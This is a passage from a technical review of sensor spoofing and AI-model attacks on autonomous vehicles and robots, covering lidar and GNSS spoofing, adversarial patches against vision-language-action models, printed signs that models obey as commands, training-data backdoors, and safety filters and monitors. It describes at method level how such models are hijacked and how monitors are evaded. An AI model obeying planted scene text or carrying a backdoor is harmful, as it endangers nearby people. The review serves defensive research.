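An attacker who cannot enter the vehicle's network may still be able to deceive its sensors. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from faint radio signals. In spoofing, a nearby transmitter sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) examines a gradual version, in which the false signal first matches the real one and then slowly takes over. A standard catalogue of attacks rates this version as potentially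 severe but highly unlikely, because it requires expertise and equipment.

The car can compare the reported position with its own motion. If its wheels are turning and its camera view is changing, a reported position that does not change must be wrong. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) tests this kind of check, but on recorded drives with altered coordinates rather than with false radio signals.

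Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. An attacker's laser can add false points, so that the car detects a wall that isn't there, or overwhelm the real reflections, so that the car fails to detect an object. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran the most realistic public test, described in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). On a private road, they aimed a roadside laser device at a car from up to 110 metres away and tried to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, its recognition software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away.

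A car at that speed needs about 20 metres just to brake. Suppose it relies on lidar alone, first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres, and takes a quarter of a second to react. It has 15.8 metres left, and if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared it reaches the pedestrian at

√(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 15.8) ≈ 7.6 m/s, or about 27 km/h.

The attack was less effective against a newer lidar that marks its own pulses to tell them from others. It hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that closer range without an attack, so the attack made no measurable difference there.

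A person was driving the 60 km/h car, so this test can't show what self-driving software would have done. In separate runs, a research vehicle with open-source driving software hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h and stopped for a non-existent wall at up to 15 km/h. The laser device was expensive, could follow only one lidar, and needed a flat, straight road and a known sensor height. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to an attack on public roads, though they acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have their own defences. Their view seems premature given the device's limits. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) also describes lidar spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because it requires precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact.

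Radio interference requires less careful aim, but the attacker must be much closer. *PhantomLiDAR* reports success rates above 80%, but in the 2024 experiment the attack worked only within 4 metres of the sensor and at less than 10 km/h. Other attacks leave obstacles visible but make the car miscalculate its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three common lidar-based positioning methods.

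*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested an attack on cameras using infrared light, which many cameras detect but people can't see. The researchers shone it on a road sign and drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. The recognition software misread the sign in about 80% to 99% of cases at 10 km/h, and 84% to 98% at 30 km/h. The researchers could not test higher speeds. The attack became less reliable at some angles because the camera picked up the light's reflection. The next section covers other misleading signs and attacks on learned models.

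### When a second sensor helps

A laser that hides a pedestrian from the lidar leaves the camera's view unchanged. This is the main reason to combine sensors, and why results on a single sensor often exaggerate the danger. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and concluded that a false reading matters only if it persists after the sensor data is combined and then changes how the vehicle moves.

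When two of a car's sensors disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on. If it brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop the car by fooling one of them, but if it brakes only when both agree, fooling one is enough to hide a pedestrian. Designers can weight the sensors by how reliable they are in the current conditions, but an attack still succeeds if it corrupts the sensor given the most weight.

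An attacker can also make the sensors appear to agree. A camera measures the direction of a car ahead much more accurately than its distance. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Hallyburton and colleagues placed false lidar points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. The camera confirmed that a car was there, and the lidar supplied the wrong distance. They showed this with real equipment, but did not fully demonstrate it with both the attacker and the target moving.

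Zhang and colleagues argue that a false vehicle some distance away may make a car brake hard if it seems to be moving into the car's path, because the software predicts a collision. They say attackers therefore don't have to place a false object right in front of the car, which is difficult with current lidar attacks.

Better sensors can reject some false signals themselves. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a lidar chip that checks whether returning pulses match those it sent. Under attack, 73% of measurements of a scene with a pedestrian 40 metres away were correct with the check, and none were without it. The researchers ran the check on recorded data, so they have not yet shown that it works in real time.

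### Demonstrations and actual misuse

| Attack | Tested on | Furthest result | Malicious use in these reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the entertainment unit | Production cars | Steering and brakes (Jeep) | None |
| Through the maker's servers | Production cars | Unlocking, starting, tracking | None |
| Through the maker's update connection | Production bus | Access to power control, with no remote stop reported | None |
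| Lidar spoofing | Commercial sensors on test vehicles | Slow collision with an inflatable car | None |
| Infrared light on signs | Cameras on a test vehicle | Misread signs | None |

The absence of reported misuse is only moderately reassuring. Kia's assurance depends on its own investigation, and victims might never notice that someone had tracked their car. Ordinary thieves also have easier options. InsideEVs mentions handheld devices that help thieves take Korean cars, and about 5 million Kia and Hyundai vehicles that were easier to steal because they lacked an immobiliser, a part that stops the engine from starting without the right key. In both cases, the thief has to be at the car.

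There is stronger evidence that governments spoof satellite navigation. Armed forces have broadcast false signals in and around war zones, mostly to protect against drones and missiles, and navigation apps have shown nearby drivers in the wrong city. Those drivers could see that the app was wrong and ignore it, but a driverless car would have to detect the error with its other sensors.

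## Can the AI model itself be tricked into dangerous movement?

A robot's AI model can choose a dangerous movement even when every computer and sensor in the robot is working properly. An attacker only has to put something in front of the camera, such as a printed picture, a patterned ball or a sign. The camera records the object correctly, and the error arises in the model. By contrast, a laser aimed at a lidar creates a false measurement.

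A VLA's policy is the rule by which it chooses movements. Li, Yin and colleagues define it in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) in a form that amounts to

a = f(image, instruction, robot state).

Here a is the next movement, f is the trained model, and the robot state is the position of the joints and gripper, which some VLAs don't take as input. A change in the image alone can change the movement. The owner usually wants this, because the robot has to reach differently for a cup that has moved to the left. The weakness is that f also responds to image details unrelated to the task.

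A much simplified model shows why a designed pattern has more effect than a random one. Suppose the model calculates a sideways movement in centimetres by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. A pattern covers 42 × 42 = 1,764 pixels and changes each by 0.5. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the arm typically moves

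√1,764 × 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.02 cm.

If the attacker matches each change to the sign of its weight, all the changes push the same way, and the arm moves

1,764 × 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.9 cm.

A real VLA has billions of weights and does much more than add, but an attacker can still search for a pattern whose small effects accumulate.

The error can then grow, because the next image shows the arm in the wrong place. For a set of simulated tasks, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the first movements after a pattern appeared. Most were 30 to 60 degrees off the normal direction. At 30 degrees, an arm is 5 cm off course after travelling 10 cm.

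### What the attacker needs to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the robot's movement. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and so needs many more attempts. White-box access is realistic because OpenVLA and several other VLAs are public. If a maker builds a robot on one of them, attackers can practise on a close copy of its model.

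An attacker can also design a pattern on one model and use it against another. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 12 models in *VLA-Hijack* and report an average failure rate of 63.68%, compared with about 18% to 21% for the best earlier methods. They argue that a VLA must find the robot's arm in the image before planning a movement, so they designed their patterns to resemble the arm. Even a plain picture of a robot arm worked better than several more elaborate attacks.

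Researchers summarise such results as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = trials in which the attack achieves its aim / all trials.

The attack's aim varies between studies. Wang and colleagues count any failure of the robot's task as a successful attack, so a robot that often fails without an attacker would still have a high "attack success rate". The rate means little unless the researchers also report how often the robot fails under normal conditions.

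### Printed patterns

In a study published in June 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether a printed patch could disrupt a real robot arm controlled by the AI model OpenVLA. The model received images from a camera above the table, and the team mounted the patch, 18 cm square, facing the camera. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of the runs without the patch and 12% of the runs with it. Its success rate at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8% with the patch.

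Drops of 60 and 50 percentage points are far too large to be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues report no runs with a harmless picture of the same size, so part of the drop may come from putting any large, unfamiliar object on the table. Their attacker also needed some access to the model's internals and a recording of the first steps of the task.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) compared black-box attack patches with a harmless one. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its simulated tasks with no patch, 39.5% with the harmless patch, and 86.0% or 79.3% with the attack patches, depending on how the team had made them. The paper calls the patches with the 79.3% failure rate "physical", which is misleading. The team designed them on a version of the model trained on recordings of real robots, but tested both kinds of attack patch in the same simulator.

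The harmless picture, which is the fair baseline, added only 16 points, and the pattern added about 40 to 47 points more than that. This suggests that the pattern also caused most of the fall in the June test, although the two set-ups differ.

By default, the black-box search sent the model 204,800 queries for each patch, in 100 rounds of 2,048. An attacker who owns the same robot could run the search in private, but a maker that runs the model on its own servers would have a good chance of noticing the queries.

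Han and colleagues also tested printed patches on a real robot arm as it put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when a patch came into view, resumed when the team removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the attack can work outside a simulator, but they give no success rate for the real arm, so the test doesn't show how reliably it works.

A flat patch has to face the camera. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, avoided this limit by putting a pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm. When they placed the ball near a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% with a VLA called RDT, and from 60.2% to 28.4% with another called Pi0. The attack was black-box, and the search took about a week on one high-end processor. The team reports no test with a plain ball.

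Both models also received the positions of the robot's joints. If Fu and colleagues are right that patterns work by confusing a VLA about where its arm is, this information should have helped, but it did not stop the attack.

Yang and colleagues also say that success dropped to nearly zero in complex simulated scenes. The robots completed about 2% of those tasks with the ball present, but only about a third without it.

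### Failed tasks and harmful movements

Most of these figures measure failed tasks, which are usually not injuries. The attack success rate counts an arm that freezes above the bread the same as an arm that swings into a person, because both fail the task.

Han and colleagues took a step towards separating them by measuring how often the simulated robot made the movement the attacker had chosen, which in this test was to stand still. The robot stood still in 25.0% of steps without a patch, 67.3% with a black-box patch and 82.0% with a white-box one. The attacker could therefore often choose how the robot failed. Standing still is a nuisance in a table-top arm, but a patch that made a car stop on a motorway could cause a crash.

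Yang and colleagues found that the simulated arms strayed from their normal path by an average of 19% to 27% of the distance between the start and end of the movement. In a half-metre reach, that is roughly 10 to 14 cm, enough to hit something beside the planned path. But none of these three teams measured contact force or the distance to a person. There is strong evidence that printed patterns can stop a VLA from doing its work, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could use one to injure a particular person.

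### Signs that a model treats as instructions

Many newer robots use models that can read, which helps them deal with door labels and roadworks. It also lets anyone with a printer put words into the model's input. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, separates this problem from other visual attacks because the model reads the words correctly but treats them as a command.

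*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs on two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B. The models made high-level decisions, such as whether to brake or which roof to land on, and other software carried them out. The paper reports success rates of up to 95.5% in aerial tracking, 81.8% in driving and 72.8% in drone landing, though its detailed results for tracking are slightly lower, at 92.0% and 92.5%.

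The signs also worked on images that the researchers had not used to design them. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer for such images.

| Decision | Images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof for an emergency landing | Simulated | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Which car a drone should follow | Simulated | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
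| Driving action | Street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle ahead | Its own camera | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign at the side | Its own camera | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the driving images even when they contained no sign, so adding the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was much easier to mislead with signs, although it was far more accurate without them. Burbano and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to GPT-4o's better ability to read text.

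The small-vehicle results, at least 87% for GPT-4o, are based on the commands the model gave in response to photographs, not on collisions. The researchers also ran one simulated drone through complete landings. It chose the safe roof in every run without a sign, but chose the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with one.

In one small-vehicle example, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as a reason to proceed and gave an unsafe command.

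The signs' wording mattered most, but their appearance mattered too. In the landing test with GPT-4o, plain black-and-white signs succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% for signs with carefully chosen colours. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the researchers, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* that much about why these models give one answer or another is still unexplained. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so people nearby might not understand what a malicious sign says.

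These results assume a lot about the attacker, who can place a sign in view, can practise on the model beforehand, and knows the robot's task and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Burbano and colleagues argue that product documents often disclose such prompts, or that the prompts leak. This is plausible for a drone built on a public model, but less so for a robotaxi whose company keeps its model private.

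Burbano and colleagues tested research systems, not commercial robotaxis, and both models date from 2024. A robotaxi may also have separate software that checks for collisions regardless of the model's output. The success rates therefore can't predict how a Waymo car would respond to the same signs.

Researchers have also persuaded robots controlled by language models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Liu and colleagues warn that even when a robot refuses in words, it may still act unsafely.

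### Backdoors in the training data

Patches and signs affect a model even if nobody has tampered with its training. An attacker who does tamper with training can plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. Liu and colleagues note that the trigger can be a phrase, a physical object or a particular state of the robot. If the trigger is the position of the robot's joints, a bystander may see nothing unusual before the robot misbehaves.

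VLAs are exposed to backdoors because they learn from demonstrations that many different people have recorded. Li and colleagues describe one widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, with about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 bad ones to a collection of that size, or 0.1% of the total. A reviewer who watches 100 demonstrations at random has a chance of

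1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

of seeing even one of them. This shows how hard it is to review the data, though not how many bad demonstrations an attacker would need.

A robot maker usually takes an existing model and trains it further on its own demonstrations. It might hope that this removes any backdoor, but the standard training method gives little reason to expect so. The method adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce the error

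L(θ) = −average of log p(demonstrated action | image, instruction, robot state; θ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the action in the demonstration. The average covers only the maker's own demonstrations. If none of them contains the trigger, the model's response to the trigger never enters the calculation, and the training does nothing directly to correct it.

Developers also often leave the image-processing part of the model unchanged at this stage, according to Li and colleagues, so a backdoor there could survive intact. Further training may weaken a backdoor by accident, because the model uses many of the same weights for all its behaviour. The formula explains why a backdoor could survive but not how often one does. Makers can't easily measure this on their own models, because they don't know which trigger to test.

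### Defences inside the model

The simplest defence is to alter each image before the model receives it. Compression or blurring should damage a fine pattern while leaving a cup recognisable. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, compression reduced the average failure rate under attack only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring only to 80.2%. Han and colleagues used much stronger compression, and their patches still made OpenVLA fail 90% of the time and π0-FAST, a second VLA, fail every time.

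These filters fail even against patches that neither team reports designing to get past them. An attacker who knew about a filter could include it in the search for a patch and might do even better.

A more selective check could look for patterns that resemble visual noise, as many earlier patches did. An attacker might respond as Han and colleagues did, by using an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. On measures of visual quality, these patches were generally closer to the unaltered scene than earlier ones. A detector that looks for noise would probably miss them, although the team did not test one.

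The benefit of extra cameras is easier to measure. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the ball reduced success by 31 to 40 points when it was in view of all three cameras, but by 14 to 19 points when it was in view of only one. The added cost is modest on a robot that already has several cameras. An attacker can still put the ball in view of more of them.

Robust training, also called adversarial training, shows the model attacks while it is still learning. The developer looks for weights θ that keep the error low even under the worst patch p:

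minimise over θ: average of [maximum over p of error(θ, p)].

The maximum inside the brackets makes this expensive, because the developer has to design attacks throughout training. Wang and colleagues needed about 50 seconds on one high-end processor to make a patch. At that speed, 10,000 patches would take

10,000 × 50 s = 500,000 s, or almost six days,

before counting the training itself. With Yang and colleagues' method, a single ball takes a week. Both Yang and colleagues and Burbano and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work, so their studies give no measured gain to set against this cost. A model trained this way may also resist only the kinds of patch it has met, and an attacker can look for another kind.

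Misleading signs need a different remedy, which is to separate the owner's instructions from text in the scene. A warehouse robot could accept orders only from staff who have logged in and ignore any writing around it. A car on a public road can't do that, because it has to respond to temporary signs and to road workers it has never encountered. Burbano and colleagues raise this objection and propose filters and special training instead, but they have not tested either.

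One compromise would be to let text in the scene make a robot more cautious but never less. A false sign could then stop a car but couldn't send it into an occupied crossing. An attacker could still use false signs to block traffic. The rule also wouldn't have helped in the aerial-tracking test, where a false label made an ordinary car look like a police car, because the drone needed to read vehicle markings to do its job.

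Monitoring means checking for signs of an attack while the robot is working. A monitor might detect the sudden changes of direction that Wang and colleagues designed their patch to cause, or an arm that stops for no reason. An attacker who knows what the monitor measures can search for a pattern that produces smooth, plausible movement towards the wrong place. Monitoring also delays the robot's reaction, and Li and colleagues warn that such delays can make a correct safety decision useless.

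A mathematical guarantee would avoid this contest between attacker and defender, because it would show that no patch below a certain size can change the model's output. Researchers have developed such guarantees for image recognition, and Burbano and colleagues suggest extending them to signs. A robot needs the guarantee to hold for a whole task, however, and not just for one image. Suppose it covers 99% of images and the gaps occur at random. The chance that it covers all 220 steps of a short simulated task is only

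0.99²²⁰ ≈ 11%.

Successive images are similar, so real gaps would cluster and the true figure would differ. Both surveys list guarantees over whole movements as an unsolved problem.

Liu and colleagues found that research on defences focuses on checking a robot's actions as it runs. This focus makes sense while models remain this easy to mislead, because checking the movement can work whether the bad command came from a patch, a sign or a backdoor.

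## What can stop a bad command from hurting someone?

Engineers can defend against a bad command by keeping intruders out, limiting how fast and how hard the robot can move, checking commands while it is running, and bringing it to a safe stop. Only the first of these defences depends on how the attack arrives. A speed limit, for example, works the same way whether the command came from a stolen password, a printed patch or a software fault. This matters because defences inside AI models are still weak.

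### Keeping intruders out

If a maker gives every robot its own secret key, rather than shared keys like those behind UniPwn, someone who takes one robot apart learns only that robot's key. Separate keys are not enough if the maker hands them out carelessly, as Unitree's cloud service did before it was fixed.

Signing protects software updates from tampering. The maker signs each update with a private key that never leaves its premises. Each robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures, and rejects altered updates. Secure boot repeats the check whenever the robot starts. But a signature shows only who released the software. An intruder in the maker's build system could get malicious software signed. Old versions with known flaws still have valid signatures, so the robot should also block downgrades to them.

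Network separation limits what an intruder can reach after getting in. The delivery robot's phone app needs to open the lid and its cloud service needs to send a destination, but neither needs access to the wheel controller. A gateway like those in cars can enforce this separation. Surve and colleagues recommend guarding every connection between a robot's layers this way, by checking who sent each message and whether its content is within safe bounds. They found tested countermeasures for several kinds of false sensor signal, but few for attacks through speech and social behaviour.

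The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, had no cybersecurity requirements before its 2025 edition. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the two editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new one requires companies to assess cyber threats, but requires measures such as user authentication and encryption only if the assessment finds that a threat could create a risk. A company that underestimates attackers could therefore do very little to protect its robots. The part of the standard for robot makers, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), also excludes household products and service robots that the public can approach, so it covers neither robot mowers nor the delivery robot.

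### Limiting speed, force and reach

The most dependable limits are physical. ISO 10218 now has a class for weak robots, whose arms weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons of force (roughly the weight of 5 kg) and move at most 250 millimetres a second. If small motors and gears set those limits, no intruder can raise them.

Stronger robots rely on software limits. These limits belong on a separate safety controller, where root access to the main computer isn't enough to remove them. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard requires these settings to be protected against unauthorised change, including by a checksum, but an attacker who can write to the controller may be able to recalculate the checksum.

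Some robots may touch people, as long as they do so gently. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn a limit on the energy of a collision into a limit on speed. If F is the largest force a body part should receive and k is its stiffness, the highest speed is

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h.

Here m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision. Suppose F is 150 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kg and 40 kg. Then μ is 8 kg and the robot may move at up to 0.34 metres per second. If the arm picks up a load that raises its effective mass to 20 kg, the limit falls to 0.26 metres per second. An attacker who falsifies the load setting could therefore make the arm move too fast without tampering with the speed limit itself.

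The standard gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes between a blow, where the person can recoil, and clamping, where the body part is trapped. A force limit alone gives little protection if the robot arm is holding a knife, because the edge concentrates the force on a tiny area.

Designers can also limit where a robot may go. A metal end stop works even if the robot's position estimate is wrong, but a software boundary relies on that estimate.

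### How far away must a person be?

A faster robot can work near people if it stops before they reach it. The technique is called speed and separation monitoring. It requires a protective separation distance, which is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines the terms. In the example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while it approaches at 1.0 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop.

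| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the zone before the sensor detects it | Part of a 0.20 m allowance |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | Part of the same 0.20 m |
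| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Part of the same 0.20 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.09 m |

Now suppose an attacker delays the sensor's messages by 0.2 seconds. The reaction time becomes 0.3 seconds, and the distance needed rises to

1.6 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.61 m.

If the robot still uses 1.09 metres, it reacts too late. The person and the robot would together cover 1.41 metres before the robot stopped, so they would collide if the person kept walking.

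The usual protection is a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if an expected message doesn't arrive in time. An attacker can still delay each message to just under the watchdog's limit. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, measured wireless delays of 30 to 39 milliseconds in a robot cell whose watchdog allowed up to 192. At the speeds in the example, the difference between 39 and 192 milliseconds adds

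2.6 × 0.153 ≈ 0.40 m.

Engineers should therefore calculate the distance from the watchdog's limit and not from the normal delay.

These terms come from an older technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard moved its distance formulas into Annex L of Part 2, which is binding, and they list no change to the terms. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is the same as the one another standard, ISO 13855, sets for placing protective equipment. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumed only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace was small, and this halved the person's share of the distance from about 0.37 to 0.18 metres.

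A robot can keep moving when someone comes closer than 1.09 metres if it slows down enough. Engineers can find the allowed speed by solving the same formula for speed. If the example robot always brakes equally hard, it may move at 0.65 metres per second when the person is 0.8 metres away, and it must stand still at 0.36 metres. The factory cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a simpler rule. A laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field, and the robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one. With boundaries at 1.09 and 0.36 metres, this rule allows 0.60 metres per second at 0.8 metres, slightly less than the formula allows.

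### A simple controller that can take over

Runtime assurance backs up a complex controller that engineers can't fully verify, such as an AI model, with a simple one that they have verified. A monitor determines when to switch to the simple controller. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller work, without having to prove anything about the AI model.

On the delivery robot, the complex controller might be a VLA and the simple one a program that only brakes. The monitor has to switch while braking can still work. At 6 km/h, or 1.67 metres per second, with braking at 2 metres per second squared and a check every 0.1 seconds, the robot needs

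1.67 × 0.1 + 1.67² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.86 m.

If the next obstacle is closer than that, the monitor must ignore the VLA and brake. The monitor should measure the distance itself, because if it relied on the perception software that mistook a crouching child for part of a scooter, it would repeat the mistake. It also needs its own computer, for the same reason as the speed limits.

Braking is a good fallback for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid can't always stop safely from its current position. Ding and colleagues describe a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still reach a balanced stop and switches to a fallback before that becomes impossible. The prediction is only a probability, so the humanoid again depends on a learned model that engineers can't fully verify.

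### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects a command instead of replacing the controller. Suppose h is the margin between the robot and a person, meaning their distance beyond the required minimum. One common type of filter, a control barrier function, requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a constant that the engineer chooses. In other words, the robot may close the margin at no more than α times h. With α = 2 per second and h = 0.5 metres, the allowed closing speed is 1.0 metre per second. At 0.25 metres it is 0.5. The robot slows as it approaches, and as long as it obeys the rule the margin never reaches zero.

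The model proposes a command u_model, and the filter selects the permitted command u closest to it:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_model‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

A safety filter leaves safe commands unchanged. Filters are attractive for VLAs because designing one requires knowing how the robot moves, but not how the VLA works.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for distance monitoring and tested it on a Universal Robots arm. They argue that ordinary monitoring causes needless stops because it assumes people move at a constant speed, so their filter also uses the person's acceleration. One version of the filter strayed 63% less from the planned path than the other, but that figure doesn't measure the improvement over ordinary monitoring.

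The guarantee also depends on the robot's brakes. Suppose an arm is closing at the allowed 1.0 metre per second with a margin of 0.5 metres, but can brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared. It needs

1.0² / (2 × 0.8) = 0.625 m

to stop. It uses up the whole margin and goes 12.5 cm into the minimum distance, so the guarantee fails. To follow the rule from that point, the arm would have to brake at α²h, or 2 metres per second squared.

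An engineer could lower α to about 1.26, which allows 0.63 metres per second at that margin and requires exactly the braking the arm has. But the same α can be unsafe at a larger margin. At 1 metre, it allows 1.26 metres per second and requires twice the braking available.

### How ordinary requests defeated seven filters

*Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attacker could exploit this weakness with ordinary requests. In one example, a visitor asks a hospital robot that is delivering medicine to fetch a glass of water as well. The robot can do either task safely, but the errand leaves its body in a different position, and its safety filter fails when it resumes the delivery from there.

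The attacker in the study is a legitimate user, so authentication doesn't help, and the robot's sensors and software all work normally. The researchers tested seven filters, including a control barrier function, and found requests that defeated every one in simulation. They then tried one case for each filter on a real Unitree G1, and the same kind of failure occurred each time.

Some filters failed because of badly chosen settings. In one case, a filter detected that the arm was too close to an obstacle and commanded it to move away, but the extra request had left the arm moving too fast. The filter's setting for how quickly to retreat was too low, so momentum carried the arm into the obstacle. Bao and colleagues prevented the collision by raising the setting. When they raised it further, the attack worked again because the arm could not move away as fast as the filter required.

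In that second failure, the filter has no feasible safe action, because every command the motors can carry out breaks its rule. This is especially likely in humanoids. As the arm moves, the part nearest the obstacle may change from the wrist to the elbow, which the motors can't move away as quickly. Two obstacles may also require movements in opposite directions. When no command satisfies the rule, four of the seven filters can relax it, so they always produce a command, but that command may be unsafe.

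The filters also check only one step ahead, so they can choose a movement that is safe now but leads to a position from which no safe movement exists. A driver who looks only at the next metre of road could similarly enter a dead end too narrow to turn around in.

According to the abstract, the researchers' search tool, SIREN, found three times as many attacks as a random search. But the results table gives 3,277 against 1,760, or 1.86 times as many, and the introduction also uses that lower figure. The number of scenarios is inconsistent too: it is 35 in the text but 40 in the table, and the table's percentages fit only 40. The random search also succeeded at least once in every scenario. This is arguably the more worrying result, because an attacker who can test requests in a simulator may not need a clever search tool.

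These numbers don't show how common the problem is. The researchers selected scenarios they already knew were vulnerable, and they say they can't estimate how often such requests exist in general. They also count a deadlock, in which the robot gets stuck, as a successful attack, so 3,277 is not the number of collisions. In the single-obstacle tests, they chose both the request and the obstacle's position, which a hospital visitor usually can't control. The G1 tests used only the robot's upper body and stationary obstacles. The attacker also has to know the filter's settings, the room's layout and the robot's next task.

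Bao and colleagues conclude that safety filters can become a source of risk. The deadlocks support this conclusion, but showing it for the collisions would require a comparison with a robot that has no filter. The study compares only runs with and without the extra request. An unfiltered arm might have hit the same obstacle, or hit it harder. The researchers also say that makers have not yet built these filters into products, so the results are a warning to designers, not evidence of a flaw in robots on sale. Two of the researchers, Yifan Sun and Changliu Liu, had helped develop some of the filters that failed, which makes the study more credible.

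The simplest fix is to stop users from inserting a request into tasks that the robot has already scheduled. This would make the robot somewhat less efficient, but a hospital robot could reasonably finish delivering medicine before it fetches water. It would also make attacks harder to time, because an attacker can't easily predict which task will come next. A robot could also return to a known posture between tasks, though the return movement would have to be safe too. Bao and colleagues didn't test this.

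Neither measure fixes the filter itself. Bao and colleagues suggest filters that adjust their settings to the task and surroundings, and filters that plan several steps ahead and always keep a safe movement available. The second kind addresses the cause more directly, but building one for a humanoid with dozens of joints is still an open research problem. Until someone solves it, makers should keep robots slow and at a distance from people even when they have a filter.

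### The emergency stop

Safety standards treat the red emergency-stop button as a backup, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) lists the protective stop separately from the emergency stop. A sensor usually triggers the protective stop, for example when a person breaks the beams of a light curtain across the entrance to a robot's workspace.

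In a conventional factory arm, both kinds of stop can work without the robot's main computer. A safety controller opens two contactors, heavy switches in the power supply, either of which can cut the power, so an intruder with root access to the main computer can't keep the power on by holding them closed. Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, cite a Siemens design of this kind with a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours. That figure covers component failures, not attacks, so the safety controller needs its own protection from intruders.

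A walking humanoid can't use this design because it falls without power, so its safe state depends on working software. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. They built a 3 by 1.5 metre test cell for a Unitree G1 EDU, with a certified light curtain, emergency stop and safety controller. These radio a stop message to the robot, and its balancing software then brings it to a standstill.

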